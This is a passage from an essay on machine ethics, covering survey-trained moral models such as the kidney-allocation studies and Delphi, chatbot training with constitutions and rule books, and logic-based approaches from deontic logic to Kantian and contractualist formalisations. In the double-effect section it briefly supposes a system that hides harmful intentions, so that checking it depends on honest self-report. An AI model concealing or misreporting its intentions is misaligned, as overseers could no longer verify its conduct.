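People don't seem to have been careless when they departed from their usual choice. They took longer over those answers and almost never changed them when a pop-up window asked them to confirm. They wavered most when the weights fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. This is what one would expect from a hard decision, and it may do little harm to a ranking. People also disagreed with one another much more than with themselves. In one of the controversial cases, 53% of the answers favoured one patient and 47% the other.

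A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found that they changed their answers to the same question 6% to 20% of the time. Some changed more systematically, using fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, while others seemed to vary at random. Models trained on people's choices had error rates 5% to 16% higher for the least stable participants than for the stable ones.

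When someone's answers change, it is unclear which one the machine should follow. The later answer seems better if she has thought more and now considers it unfair to count a patient's drinking, but the earlier one seems better if she is bored after 200 comparisons and has started looking only at age. Both changes can look the same in a table of choices, so the researcher would have to ask her why her answer changed.

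Surveys also tend to force people to choose. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, gave one group of 62 people the option of flipping a coin between two kidney patients, and made another group of 60 pick one. Those who had the option used it for 30% of their answers. A designer might ignore these answers, or count each as half a vote for either patient, but neither method reproduces what the other group did:

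| How the votes are counted | Share for the less popular patient |
|---|---|
| Group that had to choose | 17% |
| Group with a coin, coin flips ignored | 11% |
| Group with a coin, coin flips split evenly | 23% |

If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who wanted to flip a coin would have favoured the more popular patient by roughly 70 to 30 when forced to choose, so they weren't indifferent. McElfresh and colleagues list several other reasons why people might refuse to choose. Both patients may seem to deserve the kidney, or neither may, or each may be better in some way. Some people don't want to play God. A random choice is a sensible response to a near tie, but it doesn't address the objection that strangers shouldn't rank patients at all.

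### Reasons that the weights leave out

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans while they chose between kidney patients. The simplest models multiply each fact about a patient by a fixed weight and add up the results, so a third child counts as much as the first. Half of the participants didn't reason this way. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. Others ignored waits shorter than about five years, because the interviewer had told them that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Four participants changed their minds during the interview, and six were unsure of their decisions.

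A better formula could include such thresholds. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) tries to model people's own rules of thumb, such as counting each extra year of life a little less than the one before. Researchers can also save time by letting a program pick the most informative question to ask next. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns, however, that the benefit depends on what the program assumes about people's preferences. If it assumes the wrong kind of rule, it may well ask the wrong questions.

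A model can predict people's choices perfectly without capturing their moral disagreements. Some of those interviewed counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others counted it because they thought the patient was partly to blame for the illness. Both groups might choose the same patient in every comparison, and a model would then give them the same weights. But if a doctor could show that a patient had stopped drinking for good, only the second group would still have a reason to object.

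General-purpose language models are trained on far more moral argument than any kidney survey contains, but their choices can still differ from people's. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the survey questions to nine models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models chose as most people did in the easy cases but often chose differently when the considerations conflicted. Two versions of DeepSeek always favoured the younger patient, regardless of other considerations, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the lighter drinker. People chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% and 6%. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when they had that option.

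Dickerson and colleagues then trained four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on 10 more choices from each person. Training raised the best model's accuracy from 58% to 77%, no better than a simple decision tree trained on the same choices. When flipping a coin was an option, the trained models learned to use it, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice. No model could reach 100%, since people aren't always consistent. But on these results, a hospital that wanted to predict its patients' judgements would gain little by using a language model instead of a decision tree, and it could no longer read the rule behind the predictions.

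### Delphi and the judgements of a crowd

The kidney studies deal with one kind of decision and a handful of facts. In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle tried the same idea on everyday morality. They trained a language model, Delphi, on 1.7 million moral judgements drawn from several existing collections of crowd workers' answers. A user could type in almost any act and get a short verdict.

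Delphi could often take account of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong. In the 2021 preprint, human raters agreed with up to 92% of its answers, compared with 52% for GPT-3, then the leading general language model, which was tested without special training.

The researchers put Delphi online, and users soon found worse answers, including racist and sexist ones. Joseph Austerweil, a psychologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told *The New York Times* that Delphi's answers were against killing one person to save another, in favour of killing one to save 100, and against killing one to save 101. Utilitarians and their opponents disagree about how many lives, if any, would justify killing one person, but no moral theory permits it to save 100 and forbids it to save 101.

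Delphi could score highly and still make mistakes like this because the test examples resembled the training examples and most were easy, while users trying to expose its mistakes asked harder questions. An average score also counts all errors equally. An adviser that is right about table manners 99 times and wrong about killing once would score 99%, even though its one error is serious.

In *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, the researchers described Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the moral judgements of people in the United States. They acknowledged its biases and its limited awareness of other cultures, and proposed combining what it learned from examples with explicit moral principles. Freedman and colleagues had argued for a similar combination. They thought a machine that only applies a theory depends on someone's disputed choice of theory, while one that only learns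 from examples may pick up superficial patterns and can't explain why an act is wrong.

### How chatbots get their moral behaviour

Today's general-purpose chatbots also learn from a mixture of examples and principles. They start by learning to predict enormous amounts of text, which includes a great deal of moral argument along with everything else. The developer then pays people to compare pairs of answers, and trains a second model to give each answer a score, r, that fits their choices. The usual formula is:

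P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with e^r as the weight. Further training makes the chatbot more likely to produce answers with high scores. The method therefore has some of the same weaknesses as the kidney survey. It also combines different qualities into one number, since a rater may prefer an answer because it is kinder, more accurate or better written. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and reported in 2022 that the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

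Developers now also give models written principles. In a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, which Anthropic calls a constitution. A model also does some of the work of comparing answers that people used to do. Early principles came from sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

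The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is a long essay that doesn't choose a moral theory. Anthropic leaves open whether there is a single true ethics. It hopes that Claude can act well without settling the question, as many people do, and it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It wants Claude to treat moral intuitions as evidence even when nobody can fit them into a system. If an argument leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with values most people share, such as the opposition to murder, Claude should suspect the argument. A surgeon who took this advice would not take the organs of the patient with the minor illness, however good the case for doing so looked. The constitution also includes a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

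OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company first published in 2024 and has revised several times since, is more like a rule book. Much of it covers whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules rank above the instructions of businesses that use its models, which usually rank above the user's. OpenAI doesn't commit its models to a moral theory either. It wants them to present the main views fairly on disputed moral questions, but to answer plainly when there is no serious dispute, as with slavery. It also tells them not to act on their own initiative to benefit humanity.

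The two companies disagree about how much moral initiative a model should have. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, and relies on the prohibitions and on human oversight in case the training goes wrong. OpenAI would rather its models follow instructions within limits. Both approaches give employees of a private company much of the influence the kidney study gave 289 strangers. The employees can take longer than 15 seconds to decide, and anyone can read what they wrote. But the public has no vote on the text, and publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that the model follows it.

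### Whether people's judgements are the right thing to learn

The main objection to this view is that learning what people judge to be right is different from learning what is right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, compare moral judgement with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, so nobody would call it good at mathematics. Kilov and colleagues think Delphi has the same defect, since it reproduces common intuitions without the competence that ethical reasoning requires.

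A program trained on the judgements of slave owners would have learned that slavery was acceptable, and it would have scored highly when tested against the judgements of other slave owners.

Some mistakes cancel out in a large group. If each person is right slightly more often than wrong, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a very large group will almost certainly be right. Tiredness and passing moods may cause independent mistakes, but people in the same society tend to share prejudices, so asking a thousand more people would increase the machine's confidence without correcting those prejudices.

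Freedman and colleagues tried to deal with prejudice by controlling what information the program receives. Most of their participants didn't consider race an acceptable reason to prefer a patient, so the profiles left it out, and the program couldn't learn to use it. This uses people's considered views to correct their snap judgements, which seems right. Freedman and colleagues admit that it doesn't catch everything, because other facts can stand in for race. It also doesn't help with prejudices that people are willing to defend.

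A deeper reply is that the comparison with mathematics may not hold. Mathematicians can check a popular answer against a proof, but ethics has no agreed proofs, and philosophers also rely on people's judgements about cases. They reject the simple utilitarian formula largely because what it implies about the transplant case appals them. Jiang and colleagues appealed to John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that moral philosophers should collect the judgements of competent people about particular cases and look for principles that explain them.

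However, Rawls wanted judgements only from people who knew the facts, had thought carefully and had nothing to gain. In his later work, he also expected people to revise their judgements and principles in light of each other. An online worker who makes 28 life-and-death decisions in seven minutes is far from meeting these conditions. So the reply shows that human judgements are the right place to start, but it doesn't justify stopping at people's first answers. It also suggests a better survey, with fewer cases, more information, time for discussion and a chance to change one's mind.

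Supporters can also defend the method without claiming that it finds the right answer. A kidney exchange needs some way to break ties, and consulting the people affected seems better than leaving the choice to technical details of the program. The weights then work a bit like the result of a vote, which can be legitimate even when the losing side was right. For the weights to be legitimate, the organisers would have to survey the right people and exclude some questions, because majority support for killing a patient for his organs wouldn't give anyone permission to do it.

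This defence works fairly well for the use that Freedman and colleagues proposed, where every option provides the same number of transplants. Bad weights wouldn't reduce that number on the day, but they could still leave a 70-year-old with blood type O without the kidney she would otherwise have received.

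## The view that a machine's ethics should be provable

Selmer Bringsjord, who works on logic and AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State, doesn't think a good record is enough for a machine that can kill someone. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) see only two ways to establish that software deserves trust. People can run it on test cases, or they can prove that it will behave as it should. A program that has matched people's choices a thousand times may still do something terrible the next time, so they want robots to "only perform actions that can be proved ethically permissible" in a logic that people have chosen. They write of trust, but they want good grounds for relying on the software. In the lecture slides *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us*, Bringsjord and Giancola (2019) say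 that a machine that is powerful, autonomous and intelligent is dangerous.

Under this proposal, people first choose a moral code. Bringsjord and his co-authors take no side among utilitarian, Kantian and religious codes, and would even let a hospital mix them, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a deontological one for mercy killing. Programmers then translate the code into formulas and add general facts about time and action, along with particular facts such as the hospital's floor plan. Before the robot does anything that matters, it must prove that the act is permissible. If the software can't reach a verdict, the robot stops and people work out what it should do.

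Their example has two robots working overnight in an intensive care unit. One looks after a woman on life support who is likely to recover. It could switch off her life support to provide organs for five people on the waiting list, as in the transplant case. The other looks after a patient in severe pain and could withhold an expensive drug to save the hospital money. The designers write down four codes, from a harsh utilitarian one that requires both acts to a humane one that forbids both, and rank the possible outcomes from best to worst. The software then checks which codes provably lead to the best outcome. Only the code that protects both patients does, so that is the one to install. The reasoning is correct, but the designers had already decided which outcome was best.

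### A logic of obligation

Ordinary logic deals with what is the case. Deontic logic, which the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright put into modern form in 1951, also deals with what ought to be the case. It adds an operator, O. If p stands for "the patient gets her drug", then O p means that she ought to get it. With ¬ for "not", permission and prohibition need no operators of their own:

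- p is permissible if its opposite isn't obligatory: ¬O¬p
- p is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: O¬p

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out the standard system, which adds three principles to ordinary logic. The arrow means "if ... then".

- Distribution: O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If it ought to be that p comes with q, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case too.
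- No conflict: O p → ¬O¬p. If p is obligatory, its opposite isn't.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem of logic, then O p. Few people defend this as a moral claim, but it makes the system easier to study.

The usual way to picture this is to imagine every possible world and mark the ones where everyone does everything they ought to. O p then means that p is true in every marked world. The system assumes that there is always at least one marked world, and since p can't be both true and false there, obligations can't conflict. But nobody in a marked world ever breaks a duty, so these worlds are a poor guide to what people should do after someone has broken one.

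### Jones and his neighbours

In 1963 the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm turned this weakness into a puzzle with four sentences:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He doesn't go.

There is nothing strange about this situation. The sentences are consistent, and each adds something to the others. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", the closest translation is:

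1. O g
2. O(g → t)
3. ¬g → O¬t
4. ¬g

Distribution turns line 2 into O g → O t. With line 1, that gives O t, so Jones ought to tell them. But lines 3 and 4 give O¬t, so he ought not to tell them. The no-conflict principle rules out both being true, so the four seemingly harmless sentences lead to a contradiction.

Lines 2 and 3 differ in where the O stands, so an obvious remedy is to move it. There are four combinations:

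| Line 2 | Line 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | contradiction |
| g → O t | ¬g → O¬t | line 2 is redundant, given line 4 |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | line 3 is redundant, given line 1 |
| g → O t | O(¬g → ¬t) | lines 2 and 3 are both redundant |

The redundancy arises because classical logic counts a conditional as true whenever its first half is false. Since Jones doesn't go, "if he goes, he ought to tell them" is automatically true, and so is "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". Likewise, Jones goes in all the marked worlds, so "if he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true in all of them, but so is "if he doesn't go, he tells them". The original sentence was meant to stop Jones from raising false hopes, but its translation no longer does that. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* reports that in many similar systems, too,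 the sentences become inconsistent or stop being independent of one another.

Bringsjord and colleagues include the puzzle among the threats to their own approach. In their version, Jones is a surgeon who ought to perform a life-saving operation and ought to tell the patient if he is going to operate, but he doesn't operate. The puzzle arises even if the robots never break the code, because the people they work with will. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a robot whose premises contradict each other could do worse than freeze. It can prove that any act is permissible, including switching off the life support.

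### When two duties really conflict

The conflict in Jones's case comes from the translation, but other conflicts seem to be real. Suppose a doctor carelessly promises the last intensive care bed to two patients, Ann and Ben. She ought to admit Ann, but she also ought to admit Ben, which means not admitting Ann. The no-conflict principle rules this out, so either one of the promises created no real obligation or the code behind them is faulty.

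Some philosophers accept that only the weightier promise was binding in the end. Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that this leaves something out, because a person who acts for the best in such a case may still reasonably regret what she didn't do. The doctor seems to owe the other patient an apology, and perhaps help finding another bed, which would be odd if she had never had an obligation to him. This is a moral dispute, but the standard system settles it with an axiom.

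Deleting the axiom isn't enough. Suppose that O p and O¬p are both true, and let q be anything at all:

1. p → (¬p → q) is a theorem of ordinary logic.
2. By necessitation, O(p → (¬p → q)).
3. By distribution, used twice, O p → (O¬p → O q).
4. Therefore O q.

If the doctor ought to admit Ann and also ought not to admit her, it follows that she ought to set fire to the ward and that she ought not to. The same reasoning makes every act both obligatory and forbidden, so a robot that waits for a proof of permission can never act.

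### Conditional obligation

Many logicians responded to Chisholm by treating "if p, then it ought to be that q" as a single unit, written O(q/p), instead of building it from "if" and "ought". On an early account, by Bengt Hansson in 1969, O(q/p) is true when q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. Jones's four possibilities might rank like this, from best to worst:

1. He goes and tells them.
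2. He goes without telling them.
3. He stays at home and says nothing.
4. He stays at home after telling them he is coming.

In the best world overall, he goes, so he ought to go. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, and in the best world where he stays at home, he doesn't. All of Chisholm's sentences can now be true together, and none of them is redundant.

A robot also needs to know what Jones ought to do now, and the approach has trouble deriving this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox* distinguishes two ways to derive a plain obligation from a conditional one. Factual detachment goes from "p is true" and O(q/p) to O q. Deontic detachment goes from "p ought to be true" and O(q/p) to O q. Allowing both brings the contradiction back, because deontic detachment implies that Jones ought to tell them and factual detachment implies that he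 ought not to.

Suppose that if Doe kills his mother, he ought to do it gently, and that he is in fact going to kill her. By factual detachment, he ought to kill her gently, even though he could still leave her alone. But without any factual detachment, the conditional obligation seems of little use to someone who has already broken the main one. A common compromise allows factual detachment only when the condition is settled and nobody can change it. On this view, Jones ought to go and tell them he is coming while he still can, but once it is too late to go, he ought not to tell them that. Barry Loewer and Marvin Belzer's *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* develops a logic with tenses that derives actual obligations from conditional ones in certain circumstances.

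Taking time into account doesn't solve every version of the problem. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot imagined a neighbourhood where there ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, and if there are dogs, there ought to be a warning sign. There are dogs. This example has the same structure as Jones's case, but it doesn't depend on who acts or when. The encyclopedia's supplement concludes that the problem isn't easy to solve convincingly. *Models of the Chisholm set* (2016) examines another repair, which José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed in 1996.

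Engineers can choose a logic that handles the cases they expect, but the choice affects what the robot does, and specialists still disagree about which logic to choose.

### Reasons with priorities

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, starts from reasons instead of ideal worlds. He represents a reason as a default rule, which supports a conclusion unless something stronger gets in the way. Some rules have priority over others. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, a master's thesis at Saarland University, applies this to a robot that has to deliver a parcel across a narrow bridge. People sometimes stand on the bridge, and sometimes they fall into the river, where they will drown unless the robot gets them out. The robot has two rules:

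- Rescue rule: if someone is in the water, rescue them.
- Care rule: if someone is on the bridge, don't push them off.

Usually the robot can follow both rules. But suppose the rescue rule has priority, and the robot can reach a drowning man in time only by knocking a woman off the bridge.

Horty's method tests a set of rules by checking whether it contains exactly the rules that are binding, given that set. A rule is binding if its condition is true and its conclusion isn't ruled out by the conclusions of the rules in the set, or by any higher-priority rule whose condition is true. The set containing only the rescue rule passes. The rescue rule is binding because someone is in the water and no rule outranks it, and the care rule isn't binding because rescuing the man rules out what it requires. The set containing only the care rule fails because the rescue rule outranks the care rule, which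 is therefore not binding. So the robot ought to rescue the man. If the care rule had priority, the robot ought to leave the woman where she is, by the same method.

If neither rule has priority, both sets pass. Horty considers two readings of that result. On the first, the robot has both obligations, which is a genuine dilemma. On the second, it only has to fulfil one or the other. Neither reading leads to burning wards, because the method never combines conclusions from rival sets. This is an advantage over the standard system for anyone who thinks, like Williams, that duties can conflict.

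Dargasz builds these rules into a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The simplest way to make such a program moral is to reward good outcomes, but because that leans towards consequentialism, Dargasz instead adds a separate module that works out the robot's obligations from the morally relevant facts. The robot then continues its delivery within those limits. A technique called shielding can block any move that would break a prohibition, such as pushing someone off the bridge. A rescue is a task, not a prohibition, so a neural network trained for rescues handles it.

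The robot also learns its rules from feedback. Suppose it passes a drowning person because it has no rescue rule yet. A "moral judge" tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds the rule. It can learn priorities the same way. Dargasz envisions a judge such as a group of people with a stake in the system, but in the experiments, which used small simulated worlds, the judge was a program with fixed rules. The robot learned its reasons from the feedback and acted on them. One weakness Dargasz discusses is that the rules don't account for consequences or their probabilities, so an almost hopeless rescue counts as much as an easy one.

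This makes the approach similar to learning from people, except that the machine learns reasons instead of choices. A model of people's choices between kidney patients might not show why they counted heavy drinking against someone. Horty's rules would state the reason in a form anyone could read.

Someone still has to set the robot's priorities. Dargasz thinks that a robot that ranks rescue first, and therefore pushes someone off the bridge to save a drowning person, is arguably justified. That may be true if the robot can then pull both people out. But most of the philosophers Bourget and Chalmers surveyed wouldn't push the man in the footbridge case, and a judge who agreed with them might teach the robot the opposite priority.

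### Double effect

Others have tried to formalise a whole moral doctrine, so that a principle determines the verdict on a new case and nobody has to rank the reasons pair by pair. The doctrine of double effect is a natural candidate because it distinguishes harm caused as a side effect from harm used as a means. The formula with a penalty for killing couldn't make that distinction.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, allow an act with bad effects only if it meets these conditions:

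- The act isn't forbidden in itself.
- Its benefits exceed its harms by more than a set amount.
- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects aren't a means to the good ones.

The programmers have to supply a description of the situation, a value for each effect, the threshold and the agent's obligations. In their trolley cases, two people are on the main track and one other person might die to save them. Each death counts as −1, so saving two people when one dies has a net value of 1, which is above the threshold of 0.5. The programmers also add an obligation to save the two, and the program derives from it that the agent intends to save them.

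The program tests whether a harm is a means by deleting every statement that mentions the person harmed and checking whether the good effect still follows. When the agent flips a switch, the good effect still follows, because the trolley would turn onto the side track and miss the two people even if the side track were empty. If the agent instead pushes someone in front of the trolley, deleting that person leaves nothing to stop it. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing. Each case took a second or two on the computers of the time.

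Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their test for means far from perfect. It struggles when the same object appears in both effects, as when someone breaks a window with a bat. Medicine has many such cases. Suppose a drug makes a patient sick for a day and then cures her. If the program deletes every statement about the patient, it deletes the cure too, so the test seems to count her sickness as a means to her recovery and would forbid the drug. The program also cannot handle uncertainty. It omits the condition that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, because that requires difficult reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

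According to *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019), researchers have also used the same logical language to model weakness of will and virtue ethics, but finding proofs in it automatically requires new methods.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also want to check systems that other people have built. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can, so only the other complies with the doctrine. Like Purves and colleagues' example of the racist soldier, this case shows that a checker has to know what the system intends as well as what it does. They accept that this is impossible if the checker can't look inside the system. Asking the system about its intentions only helps if it answers honestly. The need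 to know intentions is a serious obstacle to checking today's language models, because their developers can look up every number inside them but can't reliably read an intention from those numbers.

### Kant's universal law

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns this test into a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. FULL takes as input a maxim, which is an act and its purpose, and a set of non-moral facts. Olson argues that this is better than writing in moral rules such as "do not harm", because people can't list all the exceptions in advance. A surgeon who cuts open a willing patient to save her life causes harm, but passes Kant's test without a special exception for surgery.

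Olson's main example is Karli, who wants money to travel and plans to get it from Jan by promising, falsely, to pay it back. The argument goes like this:

1. If her maxim were a universal law, everyone who wanted money to travel would make someone a false promise.
2. At least one other person wants money to travel, so there would be false promises in that world.
3. People believe promises to repay only if nobody breaks them. So nobody would believe such promises.
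4. A promise gets Karli the money only if Jan believes it. So her false promise wouldn't get her the money.
5. But in acting on her maxim, Karli wills that her false promise does get her the money.

She therefore wills a contradiction, and acting on the maxim is impermissible. Olson gives similar proofs for someone who murders a rival candidate to get a secure job, and for someone who never helps anybody in order to have more leisure. If every candidate murdered their rivals, Karli would be murdered too. If nobody helped anyone, she wouldn't be alive to enjoy her leisure, since everyone needs help at some point. Olson worked these proofs out on paper, whereas Singh's earlier formalisation of Kant's test, from 2022, used a theorem prover and the kind of logic that Carmo and Jones developed.

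The argument depends heavily on its factual premises, and one of them is false. People break promises to repay every day, yet lenders still lend. Olson acknowledges that promising can survive occasional failures and hopes to add terms such as "few" and "most" to the logic.

An old type of objection to Kant also seems to apply to Olson's murder proof. Suppose Karli swims at seven in the morning to have the pool to herself. If everyone who wanted an empty pool went at seven, it wouldn't be empty, so her plan would fail in the same way as the murder plan. The same steps would then show that her early swim is wrong, which is absurd.

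The result also depends on how someone describes the act. Olson points out that murdering Jan is also "destroying a collection of cells", and that a maxim in those terms might pass. Choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement, and FULL assumes someone has already chosen it.

### Contractualism

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) turns the contractualist test of reasonable rejection into a contest between arguments. It follows T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, in which each objection must come from a single person and nobody can add up several people's complaints. The inputs are the people affected, their values, a number for how strongly the matter bears on each value for each person, and the relevant facts and rules.

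In one worked example, a household robot knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette, and it must decide whether to tell that person's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3. Telling would help the partner make better-informed choices, so the partner's autonomy is also at stake, with a weight of 2. Both weights meet the threshold of 2 for a relevant reason. The program builds one argument for telling and one against. The argument against telling is based on the facts that the information belongs to the smoker and that someone else would receive it. Privacy has the higher weight, so the robot keeps the secret. If the smoker had agreed to share the information, the privacy argument would not apply.

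Because the framework doesn't add different people's reasons together, the robot would also keep the secret from ten relatives whose autonomy each had a weight of 2. That seems reasonable when the secret is about a cigarette. But in a trolley case where each of the six lives had the same weight, the arguments would defeat one another and the framework would not settle whether to save the five. Scanlon's critics have long raised cases like this against him.

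The larger difficulty is where the numbers come from. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect designers to assign them or infer them from the context, and warn that people could win arguments by exaggerating their own numbers. They also accept that the link between a higher number and an objection nobody could reasonably dismiss remains informal, even though that link is the main claim of contractualism. A partner who worries about passive smoking might have a very good objection to the secrecy, but the program would account for it only if someone had included health among the values.

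### What a proof delivers

Proofs about software are valuable even when they leave things out. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah used randomly generated programs to test compilers, which translate programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and found more than 325 new bugs. The central part of one compiler, CompCert, had been proved correct, and they found none of the errors there that they found in the same part of every other compiler they tested. CompCert still produced faulty instructions for one type of processor, because its proof, though valid, relied on a formal description of that processor that left out a limit on the size of a number.

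A hospital robot's proofs would depend on much less certain descriptions of the situation. If the household robot's records wrongly show that the smoker agreed to share the information, it can reveal a secret even though every step of its reasoning is valid. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2006 that machines couldn't work directly with ordinary language, so people had to write the formulas. Language models can now draft them, and Marcos-Vidal and colleagues suggest using one to select the relevant arguments. But the proof would start from the model's description of the situation, which nobody would have proved correct.

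Designers also have to decide what happens when the code doesn't cover an act. Under the 2006 proposal, the robot needs a proof that the act is permissible, so it stops and asks. The double effect program's first condition requires only that there is no proof that the act is forbidden, so an act that the code's writers forgot meets it automatically. Showing that no proof exists can also be impossible, because in logics as expressive as the ones used for double effect and Kant's test, no program can always tell whether a statement follows from the premises. Engineers therefore have to set a time limit and decide whether the robot may act when time runs out. Bringsjord and colleagues expected a robot's code and background facts to need no more than about four million formulas, which they thought the provers of the time could handle fast enough.

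Even a quick proof from a perfect description would show only that the act conforms to the code. The harsh utilitarian code in the intensive care example requires the robot to switch off the life support, and a prover would derive that obligation as reliably as it derives the humane one. People who can't agree on a code might prefer to weight several moral theories by how likely each is to be right.

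Bringsjord and colleagues accept that their method is useless where people can't state a code, and they strongly recommend keeping robots out of life-or-death situations when nobody can express the governing principles in clear English. Particularists, who doubt that general principles can capture morality, would say that this rules out a great many situations. But some rules, such as "Never switch off life support without a doctor's order", are easy to state, and a hospital can check whether there is an order. The hospital would learn more from a proof that the robot's software obeys that rule than from any number of successful nights on the ward. The proof wouldn't help the doctor who promised the same bed to Ann and Ben decide who should get it.

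## The view that moral theories should be weighed by their probability

A hospital committee that can't agree on a moral code for its robot could give each code a weight instead of picking one. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend the underlying idea that people should handle doubts about moral theories much as they handle doubts about facts. In one of their examples, Alice could spend £20 on a meal out or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money could do but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers, and learning more about bed nets won't resolve that doubt.

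The proposal needs two sets of numbers. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a person's credences in the rival theories add up to 1. Choiceworthiness is how strongly a theory favours an option. The expected choiceworthiness of an option a is:

EC(a) = Σᵢ C(Tᵢ) × CWᵢ(a)

Here C(Tᵢ) is the credence in theory i, and CWᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that theory. The rule is to choose the option with the highest total. Take two theories, with credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and three options:

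| Option | Theory 1 (0.6) | Theory 2 (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8.4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 4 |

Weighing the theories by probability favors B, although B isn't the best option on either theory. Someone who followed only the more likely theory would choose A, which is slightly better than B if theory 1 is true and much worse if theory 2 is.

### The case for hedging

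MacAskill and colleagues support the rule with a case in which the best choice seems to be wrong on every theory. Susan thinks it equally likely that the welfare of chimpanzees has no moral value and that it has a lot. Her first option is fine on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and her second is the reverse. Her third is slightly wrong on both. They think she should take the third, because each of the others has a 50% chance of being extremely wrong.

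It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral theories even if moral truths, unlike the weather, couldn't have been otherwise. Mathematical truths couldn't have been otherwise either, yet someone who hasn't worked out the thousandth digit of pi should be about 10% confident that it is a 7, and should pay up to ten cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is.

Other philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, deny that a person's moral doubts change what she ought to do. If slavery is wrong, a man who is 90% sure that it is acceptable still ought not to own slaves, even if owning them has the higher expected choiceworthiness. That seems right, and it means that someone who applies the formula with badly mistaken credences can still act wrongly. But the advice to follow the true theory doesn't help a committee that has to install something soon and doesn't know which theory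 is true.

### When the theories use different scales

Dividing all of theory 2's scores by ten gives A, B and C scores of 0, 0.9 and 1. The options stay in the same order under theory 2, and B is still nine tenths of the way from worst to best. But the totals become 6 for A, 5.16 for B and 0.4 for C, so A wins.

Weighing moral theories by their probability requires knowing whether a one-point gap on theory 1 matters as much as a one-point gap on theory 2. Moral theories usually don't include that information, and nothing in theory 2 determines which set of numbers is the right one. It's like choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, except that there is no common measurement for converting between the two theories' scales.

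MacAskill and colleagues show that the scales of two moral theories can't always be matched by finding something the theories agree about, even when the theories are closely related. Utilitarians count everyone's gains equally, while prioritarians give more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more good years each. Both theories imply that saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so saving one life looks like a natural common unit.

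The exchange rate between utilitarian and prioritarian points depends on whose life is used to match the two theories. Suppose the prioritarian takes the square root of each person's total years. If the women are 16, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals 9 utilitarian points. If the women are 64, saving one is still worth 9 to the utilitarian but √73 − √64, or about 0.54, to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian point equals about 17 utilitarian points.

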